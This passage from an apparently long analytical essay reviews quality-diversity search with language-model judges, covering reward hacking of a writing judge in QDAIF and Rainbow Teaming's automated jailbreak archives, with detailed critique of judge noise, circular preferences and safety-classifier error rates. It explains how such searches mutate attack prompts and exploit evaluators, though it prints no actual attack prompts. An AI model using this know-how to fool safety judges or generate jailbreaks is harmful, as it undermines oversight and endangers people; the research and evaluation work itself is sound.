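In a 2016 follow-up, *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*, Lehman, Risi and Clune made the fitness function harder to satisfy. They evolved solid objects, rendered each from six angles and multiplied the network's six confidences. An object that scores 0.9 from every angle gets 0.53, while one that scores 0.99 from one angle and 0.1 from the others gets about 0.00001. In a survey, 23 people ranked three images by resemblance to a class: one for which the network's confidence in that class was above 0.95,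 one for which it was near 0.2, and one the network confidently assigned to another class. The third image never came first in the combined rankings. This is better evidence than the 2014 paper had, but the survey covered only classes where evolution had reached high confidence, and an image could rank first without being recognisable.

### From classifiers to language-model judges

Some of the 2014 failures were specific to image classifiers. AlexNet had to divide its confidence among 1,000 objects, whereas a safety judge can answer "harmless". The image search also controlled the classifier's input directly, while a red-teaming search controls only the prompt to the target model, whose reply the judge scores. Since that reply is usually ordinary prose, a judge's false positives are more likely to be readable text with misleading features than unreadable noise. This probably makes them rarer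 but also harder to notice. People can easily see that an image of static is not a centipede, but a rater has to read a menacing scene closely to find that it contains nothing harmful.

Like an image classifier, a language-model judge can be less accurate on inputs selected by a search than on ordinary ones. LeNet classified 99% of test digits correctly, yet the search filled its archive with images that LeNet labeled as digits but that looked nothing like them. A judge's agreement with human raters on a benchmark, like LeNet's test score, measures accuracy on ordinary inputs.

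The problem persists for images even with more capable models. In *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Picbreeder with Google's multimodal Gemini 2.5 Pro in place of the human users. They prompted it with up to 1,000 different personalities. When they used all 1,000, noisy patterns that people could not interpret made up 10–20% of the archive. On the project's web page, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), they compare these patterns to the fooling images of 2014.

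The same archives scored 0.734 for variety of meaning, the highest of any AI-run version and about level with the human archive's 0.730. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro caption every image and measured how widely the captions spread. The same model had selected the images, so the score was not an independent check on their variety, and a meaningless pattern with an unusual caption could raise it. Earle and colleagues suggest captioning each pattern several times. If the captions agree, the model consistently recognizes something that people do not, and if they vary, it may be interpreting one pattern as many different things.

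## Stories and opinions scored by a language model

In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) ran MAP-Elites on short pieces of creative writing, using one language model both to score the texts and to sort them into cells. They call the method QDAIF. The search had no target model to attack, so the judge read the mutator's text directly. The work is still relevant to red-teaming because people rated 140 of the texts for quality and also labelled them, so both the model's scores and its sorting can be compared with human opinion.

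### Two questions for one judge

The search had two writing tasks. One was to give an opinion on eating vegetables and plant-based foods, and the program sorted the opinions from negative to positive. The other was to write a story about a suspicious spy and a rich politician, and the program sorted the stories from horror to romance in some runs and from tragic to happy endings in others. Each archive was a single row of 20 cells.

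In each of 2,000 rounds, the mutator received three texts from the archive as examples and wrote another like them. The judge then answered two questions about the new text. The judge was a 70-billion-parameter model from the company Aleph Alpha, far weaker than the models of 2026.

Fitness was the probability the judge gave to the answer "yes" on the first question. For stories, that question was whether the text contained a high-quality short story about the two characters, with good flow and an interesting plot. It listed repeated sentences, titles and web addresses as faults. For opinions, the question was only whether the text was about the topic.

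The second question, such as whether a story was horror or romance, set the descriptor. If the judge gave "romance" a probability of 99.7%, the story went into the last cell, which covered 99.5% to 100%. A story's position in the row therefore reflected the probability the judge gave to "romance", which is not quite the same as how romantic the story was.

The human study covered 28 experiments, each a different combination of method and task. The researchers took five texts from each experiment, spread along the row. Six people, all co-authors or selected colleagues, rated the texts, with two raters per text and 280 annotations in total. They saw only the text and the instructions. They scored quality from 1 to 5 and labeled each text as one end of the row, the other end, or "neutral". The two quality scores for a text differed by 0.9 points on average, and by two points or more in 20% of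 cases.

### The top of the scale

Human ratings rose with fitness over most of the range, but the correlation disappeared between 0.995 and 1, where Bradley and colleagues suspect reward hacking. Averaging the human ratings in their appendix gives 4.0 for the 18 texts with a fitness from 0.990 to 0.994. The 18 texts at 0.995 or above average 2.3, well below the study's overall average of 3.18.

This range is narrow, but much of a long search takes place within it. Once a cell holds a text that scores 0.99, which text replaces it depends on differences in the third decimal place.

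All 18 of the top-scoring texts came from methods that bred new texts from ones the judge had already rated highly. QDAIF produced 17, and the other came from a search that kept the 100 highest-scoring texts and ignored variety. The remaining methods scored by this judge wrote each text afresh or bred from texts regardless of score, and none of their 45 rated texts reached 0.995. Traits that fool a judge may therefore accumulate over generations, although high-quality texts would accumulate in the same way. The human ratings distinguish between the two explanations.

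### How far people agreed with the labels

The judge's label matched a given rater's 73% of the time, as often as the two raters matched each other. When the raters agreed on a label, the judge chose the same one 82% of the time, or 95% if that label was not "neutral".

By this measure, the judge labelled about as well as a person. But the two higher figures exclude the hard cases, which also fill cells. The comparison also merged the 20 cells into three groups, so it doesn't test whether people could tell neighbouring cells apart. In one run, four of the five rated stories began with a politician hiring a spy, and in three of those the politician's son then recognised him. The endings varied, and the raters mostly confirmed the labels, but the run did not produce 20 clearly different stories.

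Agreement also depended on the prompt. When the researchers gave the judge eight worked examples of horror and romance, its agreement with people on genre fell from 80% to 57%, although the quality ratings of the resulting stories rose.

In a further experiment, GPT-4 wrote poems, rated them from 1 to 10 and sorted them by form and tone. Its ratings of the same poem never varied by more than a point. This consistency rules out much random noise but not blind spots, and the experiment had no human ratings for comparison. GPT-4 labelled one three-line poem a romantic sonnet and gave it 7 out of 10. Its labels also did not always match the form the program had told it to write. For example, it labelled several poems as hymns after being told to write limericks. Filing each poem under the requested form would have put these under limericks, so the two ways of labelling can produce different archives.

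### The human QD score

Bradley and colleagues compared whole archives using a version of the QD score built from the human ratings. For each of the three labels, they averaged the quality scores of the texts a rater gave that label. They added the three averages, counting an unused label as zero, and divided the sum by 15, the maximum possible. Suppose a rater calls three opinions positive and scores them 4, 3 and 2, calls two neutral and scores both 5, and calls none negative. The averages are 3, 5 and 0, so the human QD score is 8/15, or 0.53. The published figure is the mean over the two raters.

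The main comparison was with fixed few-shot prompting. The model wrote 2,000 texts, each prompted with the same three hand-written examples, and the researchers looked at the highest-scoring text in each cell. Like QDAIF, this method selects texts using the judge's evaluations, but it doesn't use the selected texts to generate new ones.

By the judge's scores, QDAIF won easily. It came close to the maximum QD score of 20 and did significantly better than every baseline on every task. By the human scores, the two methods were level on average, and the average hides opposite results:

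| Task | Fixed few-shot | QDAIF |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions | 1.000 | 0.617 |
| Stories, by genre | 0.650 | 0.767 |
| Stories, by ending | 0.650 | 0.933 |
| Average | 0.767 | 0.772 |

QDAIF did better on both story tasks and much worse on opinions. The five rated opinions from each method show, cell by cell, where the judge and the raters disagreed. Cell 0 is the most negative and cell 19 the most positive.

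| Cell | Fixed: fitness | Fixed: human rating | QDAIF: fitness | QDAIF: human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.977 | 5.0 | 0.997 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 0.971 | 5.0 | 0.995 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 0.940 | 5.0 | 0.998 | 2.5 |
| 13 | 0.905 | 5.0 | 0.998 | 3.5 |
| 19 | 0.991 | 5.0 | 0.999 | 2.5 |

In every cell, the judge scored QDAIF's text higher, but people preferred the other one. If the two sets had competed in one archive, the program would have discarded five texts that people had rated perfect.

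The likely reason is the question given to the judge. QDAIF's opinion in cell 19 repeats one sentence about preferring vegetables to meat at restaurants three times, with small additions. The judge only had to decide whether the text was about the topic, and it is. The question for stories was about quality and listed repetition as a fault, and on those tasks the search produced texts that people liked. The tasks also differ in other ways, so this explanation is plausible but not proven.

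The judge's scores also did not reflect an improvement that people noticed. When the researchers replaced the 13-billion-parameter mutator with models of 30 billion and then 70 billion parameters, the average human rating of the stories rose from 3.43 to 3.60 and then 4.03. The QD score did not rise with model size, and the largest model ended with the lowest of the three.

One test did confirm the variety without relying on the judge. GPT-4 wrote 100 solutions to a list-sorting programming problem with QDAIF, and another 100 when just asked for a solution each time. Nearly the same number passed the problem's tests, 77 and 78. But 53% of QDAIF's solutions avoided the most common sorting method, compared with 5% of the second set. The QD scores differed only slightly, at 47 and 43 out of 90, so the judge's score understated the gain in variety here. But the test covered a single problem,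 and correctness is much easier to check in code than in a story.

### Texts that echo the query

Bradley and colleagues also tried a cruder fitness function on the opinions task. It used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A candidate's fitness was the similarity between its list and the list for the query "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods".

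The text most similar to a query is the query itself, and the search moved towards it. Of the 20 texts that people rated from these runs, seven had fitness above 0.9. All seven were near-copies of the query, such as "Random opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods", and both raters gave them the lowest possible score. The texts that people liked best had fitness between about 0.6 and 0.75. In each of four set-ups, the human QD score was lower with embeddings (0.24 to 0.50) than with the judge (0.35 to 0.83).

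Aleph Alpha's *Quality Diversity through AI Feedback*, a blog post of May 2023, describes an earlier experiment that scored reviews of the film *Die Hard* by their similarity to a phrase that meant "review of Die Hard". Some of these reviews also turned into near-copies of the phrase. One, classified as positive, read "This is review for the movie Die Hard." In a larger version of the experiment, with 400 cells, the search reached a QD score of 136, compared with 42 for the baseline. Nobody reported human ratings, so it is unclear how much of that lead came from near-copies.

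### Starting without examples

Asking the judge a question worked better than using embeddings, but it did not prevent this kind of hacking. The QDAIF results in the tables above come from seeded runs, which began with three hand-written texts chosen to cover the range of the row. In unseeded runs, the mutator wrote the first texts without examples.

The judge gave seeded runs a slightly higher QD score than unseeded runs, but the difference was within the margin of error. Human raters scored seeded runs much higher, with a human QD score of 0.772 compared with 0.383 for unseeded runs, and the gap appeared on all three tasks. In the raters' view, searching without examples did about half as well as using three good examples and no search.

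The unseeded run on genre is the clearest case of hacking in the study. Both raters gave the lowest score to four of its five rated texts, all of which were blurbs that praised a story without telling it. One read, "The story is well written and has a lot of suspense," and had a fitness of 0.995. The judge was asked whether the text contained a high-quality story with an interesting plot, and saying that the story was good was enough to score highly. Another blurb was in the most romantic cell, which means the judge assigned a probability of at least 99.5% to its being a romance. Both raters called it neutral, so this one bad text inflated both the measured quality and the measured variety of the archive.

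Flaws also spread from cell to cell. In an unseeded run on endings, all five rated stories opened with the title and author of the same John le Carré novel, although the judge's question listed titles as a fault. Four of the five had a fitness above 0.99. They came from cells across the row, from tragic endings to happy ones. In an unseeded run on opinions, all five texts repeated a line from the mutator's own instructions.

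A slower mutator, which changed only one of a parent's three examples at a time, reduced the problem. It raised the average human QD score of unseeded runs from 0.383 to 0.540. On opinions, its unseeded run scored 0.833, higher than either seeded QDAIF run on that task. So starting without examples makes hacking more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

Ten of the 18 texts with a fitness of at least 0.995 came from unseeded runs, and their average human rating is about 1.5. The seven from seeded QDAIF runs average 3.4. For texts with a fitness just below 0.995, the averages are 3.2 for unseeded runs and 4.4 for seeded runs. Ratings fell at the top of the fitness scale in both groups, so the unseeded runs do not explain the whole drop. However, five of the seven seeded texts came from the same opinions run, so the evidence for hacking in seeded runs is weak.

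### Small samples and untested remedies

Each human QD score for a task comes from five texts and two raters. QDAIF and fixed prompting are tied, because changing one rater's score by a single point could have moved a method's average over the three tasks by 0.011, twice the gap between the two methods.

Larger gaps can be unreliable too. One baseline used the same three examples as fixed prompting but shuffled their order. Its human QD score was lower than fixed prompting's on opinions (0.728 against 1.000) and higher on genre (0.861 against 0.650). Bradley and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models are sensitive to the order of examples, but with five texts per set, chance might also produce a gain on one task and a loss on another. The reversal on opinions is larger than either of these differences, and the gap between seeded and unseeded runs is larger still, so both are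 easier to believe. The 18 top-scoring texts came from only eight runs, and texts from the same run often share phrases, so they amount to fewer than 18 independent observations.

The raters were some of the method's developers and their colleagues. They rated the texts blind, but if they recognised the method's style, they had more reason to favour it than to mark it down. That makes their low ratings of its top-scoring texts more convincing.

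The paper proposes two main remedies but tests neither. The first is to fine-tune a model with human feedback so that it learns to spot texts evolved to fool a judge. This may not work well, because retraining did little for most of the digit classifiers of 2014. The second is to score texts with several different models in the hope that they have different blind spots, though the safety judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* shared some.

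The study's results support starting the search from good examples, a less resource-intensive measure that the appendix also suggests. This keeps the search close to texts that people like, but it makes the output somewhat less original, and it did not prevent the repetitive opinions.

The other, which the researchers did not try, is to stop rewarding small differences at the top of the scale, for instance by treating every score above 0.99 as a tie. This would have kept some good texts from being replaced by worse ones. But the first text to reach 0.99 would then keep its cell permanently, as with a yes/no verdict, and several of the stories that opened with a book title scored just above 0.99. The right cut-off would also differ between judges and between questions, so finding it would require human ratings of texts from the search.

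## Rainbow Teaming's safety archive

Rainbow Teaming was the first method to attack language models with quality-diversity search. Samvelyan and colleagues, at Meta, University College London and Oxford, published it in 2024. Bradley and colleagues had given each story a numerical score, but Rainbow Teaming used a judge that compares two responses. After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 judged about 92% of the attacks in the archive successful against two Meta models, Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% successful against two less guarded models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These models are now old, but the paper includes a human check and several comparisons between evaluators, so readers can work out how far such figures depend on the evaluator.

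### How a prompt wins a cell

The safety archive pairs each of ten risk categories, such as fraud or self-harm, with each of ten attack styles, such as slang or role play. The mutator, a Llama 2 70B model, wrote the first prompts from scratch for each risk category and then rewrote them in the attack styles.

Each later round follows MAP-Elites, except that the program picks the new prompt's cell in advance. The mutator rewrites the parent twice, first for the cell's risk category and then for its attack style, and the program drops the result if it is too similar to the parent. Otherwise, the judge compares the target's answer to the new prompt with the answer stored for the cell's elite.

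The judge is also a Llama 2 70B model. It reads the two responses without the prompts and must choose the more unethical, illegal or dangerous one, with no option to declare a tie. Under its instructions, offensive language, encouragement of dangerous acts and step-by-step criminal instructions make a response worse, while refusals, warnings and suggestions of safer alternatives make it better.

Hiding the prompts prevents an alarming request from making a harmless answer look worse. But without the prompts, the judge also can't check whether the answer suits the cell, so a detailed answer about fraud could win a self-harm cell if the mutator had drifted off topic.

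The evaluation loosely checks the risk category in each label, because Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, counts a success only if the response violates the cell's risk category. No later step checks the attack style, so a prompt that the mutator failed to turn into slang would still fill a slang cell.

The judge votes four times on each pair of responses, twice in each order. If it always picked the first response, the votes would split evenly. Samvelyan and colleagues don't specify how they handle ties, but a new prompt has to win to replace the elite, so a tie presumably changes nothing.

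The judge rereads the elite's response at every challenge, so one lucky score doesn't protect the elite for the rest of the search, as it would if scores were recorded. However, the published algorithm stores that response and never samples another from the target, so an unreliable prompt can keep its cell because of one lucky response.

### Comparing instead of scoring

Samvelyan and colleagues chose comparisons over numeric scores partly because scores reach a maximum, and partly because models agree with people more often on comparisons. They consider this agreement especially important in a search that might exploit the evaluator. The evidence they cite for it came from judgments of which ordinary chatbot answer was more helpful. *Who can we trust?* (2026) still describes comparisons as generally more stable and closer to human judgment, but notes that they often contradict one another.

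To test their choice of pairwise comparison, Samvelyan and colleagues ran a version that used Llama Guard's "unsafe" probability as fitness. A new prompt replaced the elite whenever its response got a higher probability. Compared with the pairwise version, this raised the attack success rate (ASR) measured by Llama Guard but lowered the ASR measured by GPT-4. The researchers also read the prompts and judged them worse. The archive rarely changed once the Llama Guard scores reached their maximum, while the pairwise version kept replacing elites.

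They call this reward hacking, and the evidence supports them. The search most likely found responses that Llama Guard scored too highly. The evaluators' different criteria don't explain the result, because GPT-4 counted any unsafe response, whereas Llama Guard required a violation of the assigned category. A response that truly met Llama Guard's narrower test should usually have met GPT-4's too.

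The test is weaker evidence that pairwise comparison itself helps, because it changed both the judging method and the model. The pairwise version used Llama 2 70B, a general-purpose model, with detailed instructions, while the scoring version used Llama Guard, a specialised classifier. A fairer test would have also used Llama 2 70B to score responses singly. Llama Guard may have been easier to fool, and nobody rated the responses from either version by hand.

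### Refinement or churn

Samvelyan and colleagues interpret the continued updates as a sign that the pairwise search was still improving its prompts. But a judge that makes random errors or contradicts itself also produces updates.

The listed settings give 2,000 iterations with batches of 32 prompts, or 64,000 new prompts. The similarity filter drops about 24% of them, which leaves some 49,000, or about 490 challenges for each of the 100 cells. (Another passage gives the usual batch size as 16, which would halve these figures.)

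With a perfect judge and new prompts of random quality, the prompt in a cell would be replaced about seven times in 490 challenges, with fewer than one replacement in the second half of the run. With a judge that flipped a coin for each of its four votes, a new prompt would win at least three votes 31% of the time, so the cell's prompt would be replaced about 150 times, at a steady rate. The scale on the published plot of total updates runs to 5,000, which would be 50 per cell. A total near that would lie between the two cases, but it would not show which one the judge more closely resembles, because prompts bred from strong parents should improve over time and win more often than random ones.

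Even rare errors add up over so many challenges. If the judge prefers the worse response 1% of the time and nearly all challengers are worse than the elite, a cell will have about five wrong replacements in a run, with a 99% chance of at least one.

How much damage this does depends on how quickly the search finds another working attack. Suppose the judge makes the wrong choice in 1% of comparisons between a harmful and a harmless response. In the long run, the chance that a cell holds a real success is then:

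| New prompts that truly succeed | Chance that the cell holds a real success |
|---|---|
| 20% | 96% |
| 2% | 67% |
| 0.2% | 17% |

With a slightly unreliable judge, the archive can lose working attacks that a perfect judge would always keep. Easy cells soon regain a working attack, but hard cells spend most of their time holding failed ones.

A 1% error rate is plausible for four votes. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the model's own majority. If every call had that error rate, the wrong response would win at least three of four votes 0.9% of the time. But the rate varied widely between questions and exceeded 20% for more than a quarter of them. At a rate of 40%, the wrong response would win 18% of the time.

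Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, so the average overstates how often a judge would change its verdict when comparing a refusal with a full set of criminal instructions. It better reflects the later stages of a search, when both responses may be harmful. On average, a majority vote needed 11 calls to match the 50-call verdict 95% of the time. Rainbow Teaming already used four of the seven model calls in each round for the judge, and raising that to 11 would have doubled the total.

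### Judges that go round in circles

Besides random noise, intransitive preferences can also cause churn. A judge may prefer response B to A, C to B, and A to C. In a single cell, B then replaces A, C replaces B, and if the mutator writes something like A again, it replaces C. The cell can keep changing this way indefinitely, even if every verdict is perfectly repeatable.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens when a model compares answers to general instructions. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) and *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, give figures for other models. Deciding each comparison by coin flip would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, since two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are circular.

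| Judge | Triples with circular preferences | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4–8% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 21–23% | Xu and colleagues |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.6% | Tripathi and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.8% | Tripathi and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |
| Llama 4 | 12.2% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |
| Gemini 2.5 | 15.3% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |

The three sources used different questions, so their figures are not directly comparable. But in *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) summarize the literature as finding that circular preferences are common and that weaker judges have more of them. None of these tests used Llama 2 70B or asked about harm. Llama 2 70B is older than most of the models in the table, so it was probably not among the more consistent ones.

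For GPT-4-Turbo, cycles were most frequent when all three answers came from models of similar ability. The same situation arises in an archive cell late in a search, when the elite and its challengers are all fairly strong.

Swapping the order of the responses helps only in part. Xu and colleagues found that it reduced GPT-4-Turbo's circular preferences by 17% to 44% compared with random order, but slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Some cycles remained even where order had no effect on any of the three verdicts. Asking the judge to reason step by step and allowing ties each made cycles more frequent. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found more cycles with step-by-step reasoning, although the verdicts became more accurate.

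Voting can even create cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a model may switch between several internally consistent rankings, and that pooling them makes it look incoherent. Suppose a safety judge ranks by practical detail on a third of its calls (A, B, C), by offensiveness on another third (B, C, A) and by encouragement on the rest (C, A, B). Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two-thirds of calls. With four votes, each of these preferences gets at least three votes 59% of the time. With 50 votes, each would almost always get a majority, so adding votes would reinforce the cycle.

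Tripathi and colleagues also question whether small preferences between similar responses mean anything. They rewrote answers to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing their content. This reversed 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of preferences based on scoring each answer separately. When two answers followed their instructions equally well, Llama 3.3 70B gave them the same score 93.2% of the time when scoring them separately, but declared a tie in only 3.2% of direct comparisons.

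Those results point against the argument for Rainbow Teaming's judge. Samvelyan and colleagues object that numeric scores stop distinguishing between prompts at the top of the scale. But if the responses there are equally harmful, equal scores are correct, and a judge that has to pick a winner will choose on some basis other than harm. Tone is a likely basis, since the judge's instructions mention offensive phrases. Over hundreds of comparisons, the search could favor lurid responses over more dangerous ones written plainly.

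Some of the churn is harmless, because replacing a working attack with an equally good one doesn't lower the success rate and gives the mutator new material. The pairwise version ended with a higher GPT-4 ASR than the scoring version, so its errors did not cancel out its advantage. But a count of updates can't show that the prompts were still improving. To test that, people would have to compare early and late elites from the same cells without knowing which were which.

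### Llama Guard's part in the search

The figure of 490 challenges per cell is an average, and the distribution may have been very uneven because the program aimed more of its new prompts at cells whose elites had low Llama Guard scores. The algorithm gives each cell a weight of e^(F/t), where F is the elite's Llama Guard score and t is a constant set to 0.1. As printed, this formula would favour cells with high scores. According to both the text and the comment beside the formula, the program favours low scores, so the exponent was presumably meant to be negative.

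With a negative exponent, a cell that scores 0.1 gets about 3,000 times as many tries as one that scores 0.9. In an archive where 95 elites score 0.95 and five score 0.10, the five low-scoring cells would receive more than 99% of the new prompts, and the other 95 would rarely face a challenge.

The judge is therefore fairly unlikely to replace an elite by mistake if Llama Guard rates it highly, because few candidates are compared with it. Late updates may come mostly from a few cells whose scores stay low, including some where the judge is choosing between two refusals. Candidates would be spread evenly across cells again only if all the cells reached similar scores.

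It also means that Llama Guard affected which prompts survived, although the program never used its score to decide a comparison. If Llama Guard counted a failed attack as a success, that prompt tended to stay because the program rarely sent challengers to its cell. The program kept challenging a working attack that Llama Guard had missed until another prompt replaced it. This favours prompts that Llama Guard counts as successes, whether or not they are, so GPT-4's lower figures deserve more weight.

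GPT-4's verdicts do support one of the method's central ideas, which is to carry attacks from one cell to another. By GPT-4's scoring, the full search beat a version that wrote every prompt from scratch and another that mutated prompts only within their own cells. This evidence could be misleading if the same traits led both the Llama 2 judge and GPT-4 to wrong verdicts.

### One hundred responses read by people

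Four of the paper's authors each labelled 100 responses as harmful or not, using Llama Guard's list of harms. They didn't know how the sample had been put together or how the two automatic evaluators, GPT-4 and Llama Guard, had labelled the responses. On average they labelled 70% harmful, compared with 66% for GPT-4 and 77% for Llama Guard.

Two people agreed on 83% of the responses. GPT-4's labels matched a person's on 81%, and Llama Guard's did on 78%. Samvelyan and colleagues conclude that both models are good substitutes for human raters. But when most responses are harmful, two raters will often agree by chance. If each independently calls 70% harmful, they will agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The kappa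 values below are calculated from the published averages.

| Pair | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 83% | 58% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 and a person | 81% | 56% | 0.56 |
| Llama Guard and a person | 78% | 61% | 0.44 |
| GPT-4 and Llama Guard | 79% | 59% | 0.49 |

GPT-4 still comes close to a second person, while Llama Guard falls clearly behind.

The same averages reveal what kind of errors each evaluator made. Llama Guard and a typical rater disagreed on 22 of the 100 responses, and Llama Guard called seven more harmful than the rater did. So on average there were 14.5 responses that only Llama Guard called harmful and 7.5 that only the rater did. Repeating this for GPT-4 and for a second person, with one rater's labels as the standard, gives:

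| Evaluator | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second person | 88% | 88% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 89% | 84% | 75% |
| Llama Guard | 81% | 89% | 52% |

Llama Guard flagged almost half of the responses that a rater considered harmless, though this figure is rough because there were only about 30 such responses. The second rater's specificity was 72%, which shows that many of these responses were hard to classify and that some of the apparent judge error is disagreement about what counts as harm.

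People confirmed that most of the prompts the Llama 2 judge had selected worked. The unseeded story searches sometimes filled their cells mainly with mistakes, but this search did not.

The check does not directly test the headline figure of 92%, though, because that figure is for archives made without a system prompt (a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message). The researchers drew the 100 responses from archives for two sizes of Llama 2, some made without a system prompt and some with one that told the target to be safe. Attacks succeeded much less often with the safety prompt, which probably explains why GPT-4's figure for the sample was only 66%.

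The error rates from the sample can't be applied to the headline results either. With a sensitivity of 84%, GPT-4 would give a success rate of at most 84% even if every attack worked, yet it gave 92%. Correcting for judge errors turns both GPT-4's 92% and Llama Guard's 95% into an impossible 114%. Both evaluators must have had different error rates on the headline archives, perhaps because the responses there were more plainly harmful. The true rate may well be close to 92%, but the human labels can't be used to check this. Labelling 100 responses drawn only from those archives would have answered the question.

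Other results give some evidence that the evaluators judged the responses themselves and didn't just flag whatever the attacks produced. According to Llama Guard, prompts evolved against Mistral 7B worked 96% of the time on Mistral but only 1% of the time on Llama 2-chat 7B. Samvelyan and colleagues also trained Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse 1,200 of the evolved prompts. On 300 others, the attack success rate then fell from 92% to 0.3% according to GPT-4 and from 95% to 0.7% according to Llama Guard. A new search against the retrained model still reached a success rate of 39%. Both evaluators could clearly recognise a refusal, but these tests don't show how they handled answers that sounded compliant but contained little harmful content.

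### Where the evaluators disagreed

The evaluators gave similar figures when attacks were easy and very different ones when they were hard. The experiments with system prompts on Llama 2-chat 7B show the gap opening:

| System prompt | GPT-4 ASR | Llama Guard ASR | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 95% | 3 points |
| Asks for helpfulness | 82% | 93% | 11 points |
| Asks for safety and helpfulness | 51% | 74% | 23 points |

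Llama Guard's low specificity would produce this pattern, because false positives add more to the measured rate when fewer attacks really work.

Correcting both safety-prompt figures with the error rates from the human check gives an estimated true ASR of 44% from GPT-4's labels and 63% from Llama Guard's. These estimates still disagree, so the error rates measured on the sample don't apply exactly to these archives. The Llama Guard column alone would suggest that the safety prompt stopped about a fifth of the attacks, while GPT-4's labels put the share at nearly half.

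The gap was even larger when the researchers aimed the search at 100 specific harmful requests from *JailbreakBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks. They generated 1,000 prompts, sampled four responses to each and counted a prompt as successful if any response was harmful. The benchmark's own classifier found eight successful prompts, covering seven of the requests. Llama Guard found 66, covering 41.

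Some of this gap comes from different criteria. The benchmark's classifier checks whether the particular request was jailbroken, while the researchers gave Llama Guard the harmful behaviours as categories to detect. A response could touch on a forbidden behaviour without doing what the request asked. Classification errors could explain the gap just as easily. If Llama Guard wrongly flagged only 1.5% of harmless responses, with four tries per prompt, it would add about 58 false successes to the benchmark's eight, for a total of 66.

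Both classifiers ranked Rainbow Teaming ahead of PAIR, an earlier attack method. A version of PAIR with the same mutator produced 2,000 prompts, of which the benchmark's classifier accepted one and Llama Guard accepted 14. Because the classifiers agree on the ranking, it is more trustworthy than either count. Rainbow Teaming's higher count is still only 6.6% of the prompts, far below the 92% of the main archives. Any harmful text about fraud or scams counts for the "fraud and scams" cell, so the mutator can search for whatever the target will write, but a specific request gives it far fewer options.

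Earlier tests of Llama Guard had already given mixed results. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), the paper that introduced PAIR, found that it agreed with people about 80% of the time, and chose it because it had the lowest false positive rate of six candidates. On the 300 examples in *JailbreakBench*, it agreed with people only 72% of the time, and the benchmark adopted Llama 3 70B instead. Newer classifiers can also give inconsistent results. *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of attacks spread over several messages, scored the same attacks with two recent safety models and got success rates that differed by about 30% for two of its targets.

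### Filtering out near-copies

The grid's categories overlap, so one prompt can plausibly fit several cells. To stop the mutator from filling cells with near-copies, the program compares each new prompt with its parent using BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, and discards new prompts that are too similar. Samvelyan and colleagues also ran the search without this filter and measured self-BLEU, the similarity of the archive's prompts to one another.

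| | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| ASR (GPT-4) | 92% | 99% |
| Self-BLEU | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Compression ratio | 3.10 | 6.35 |

The compression ratio shows how much smaller the archive becomes when a standard program compresses it. More repetitive text compresses further.

Without the filter, the search reached a nearly perfect ASR by reusing its most effective prompts in many cells. Even if all of GPT-4's verdicts were right, the unfiltered archive would be much less varied than its coverage suggested. The filter lowered ASR by seven points, a reasonable trade-off for an archive meant to reveal different weaknesses.

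The filter compares a prompt only with its parent, so two children of the same parent can both pass even if they closely resemble each other. It also compares only wording, so a prompt that reuses its parent's trick in different words passes. A trait that fools the judge could therefore spread across the archive if the mutator rephrased it each time.

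## Rainbow Teaming's cybersecurity and trivia archives

Samvelyan and colleagues also built archives of cybersecurity attacks and trivia questions, with different judges. The cybersecurity judge gave only a yes or no. It both guided the search and measured the result, whereas in the safety experiments different models did these two jobs. The reported success rate was 100% against all four targets, but human experts put it between 80% and 94%. In the trivia search, a question succeeded if a judge preferred a larger model's answer to the target's.

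### A perfect score in cybersecurity

The cybersecurity grid had 100 cells. One axis listed ten attacker tactics, such as reconnaissance and exfiltration (stealing data), from MITRE's standard ATT&CK catalogue. The other sorted prompts by length into ten bins, from 100 to 1,000 characters. The search started from 16 prompts from CyberSecEval, Meta's benchmark of cybersecurity risks, and ran for 200 iterations, a tenth as many as the safety search.

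Length is easy to measure but is a weak indicator of variety. If the mutator pads a 200-character request to 900 characters, the same attack fills a second cell. A full grid might therefore contain only ten distinct attacks, one per tactic.

The judge also came from CyberSecEval and consisted of two models. Llama 2-chat 70B analysed the target's response, then CodeLlama 34B, a Meta model specialised in programming, classified the response as malicious or benign. The judge's figures cover three runs per target, while the experts' cover one.

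| Target | Judge | Experts | 95% interval for the experts' figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 100% | 94% | 88–97% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 100% | 92% | 85–96% |
| Llama 2-chat 70B | 100% | 80% | 71–87% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 100% | 80% | 71–87% |

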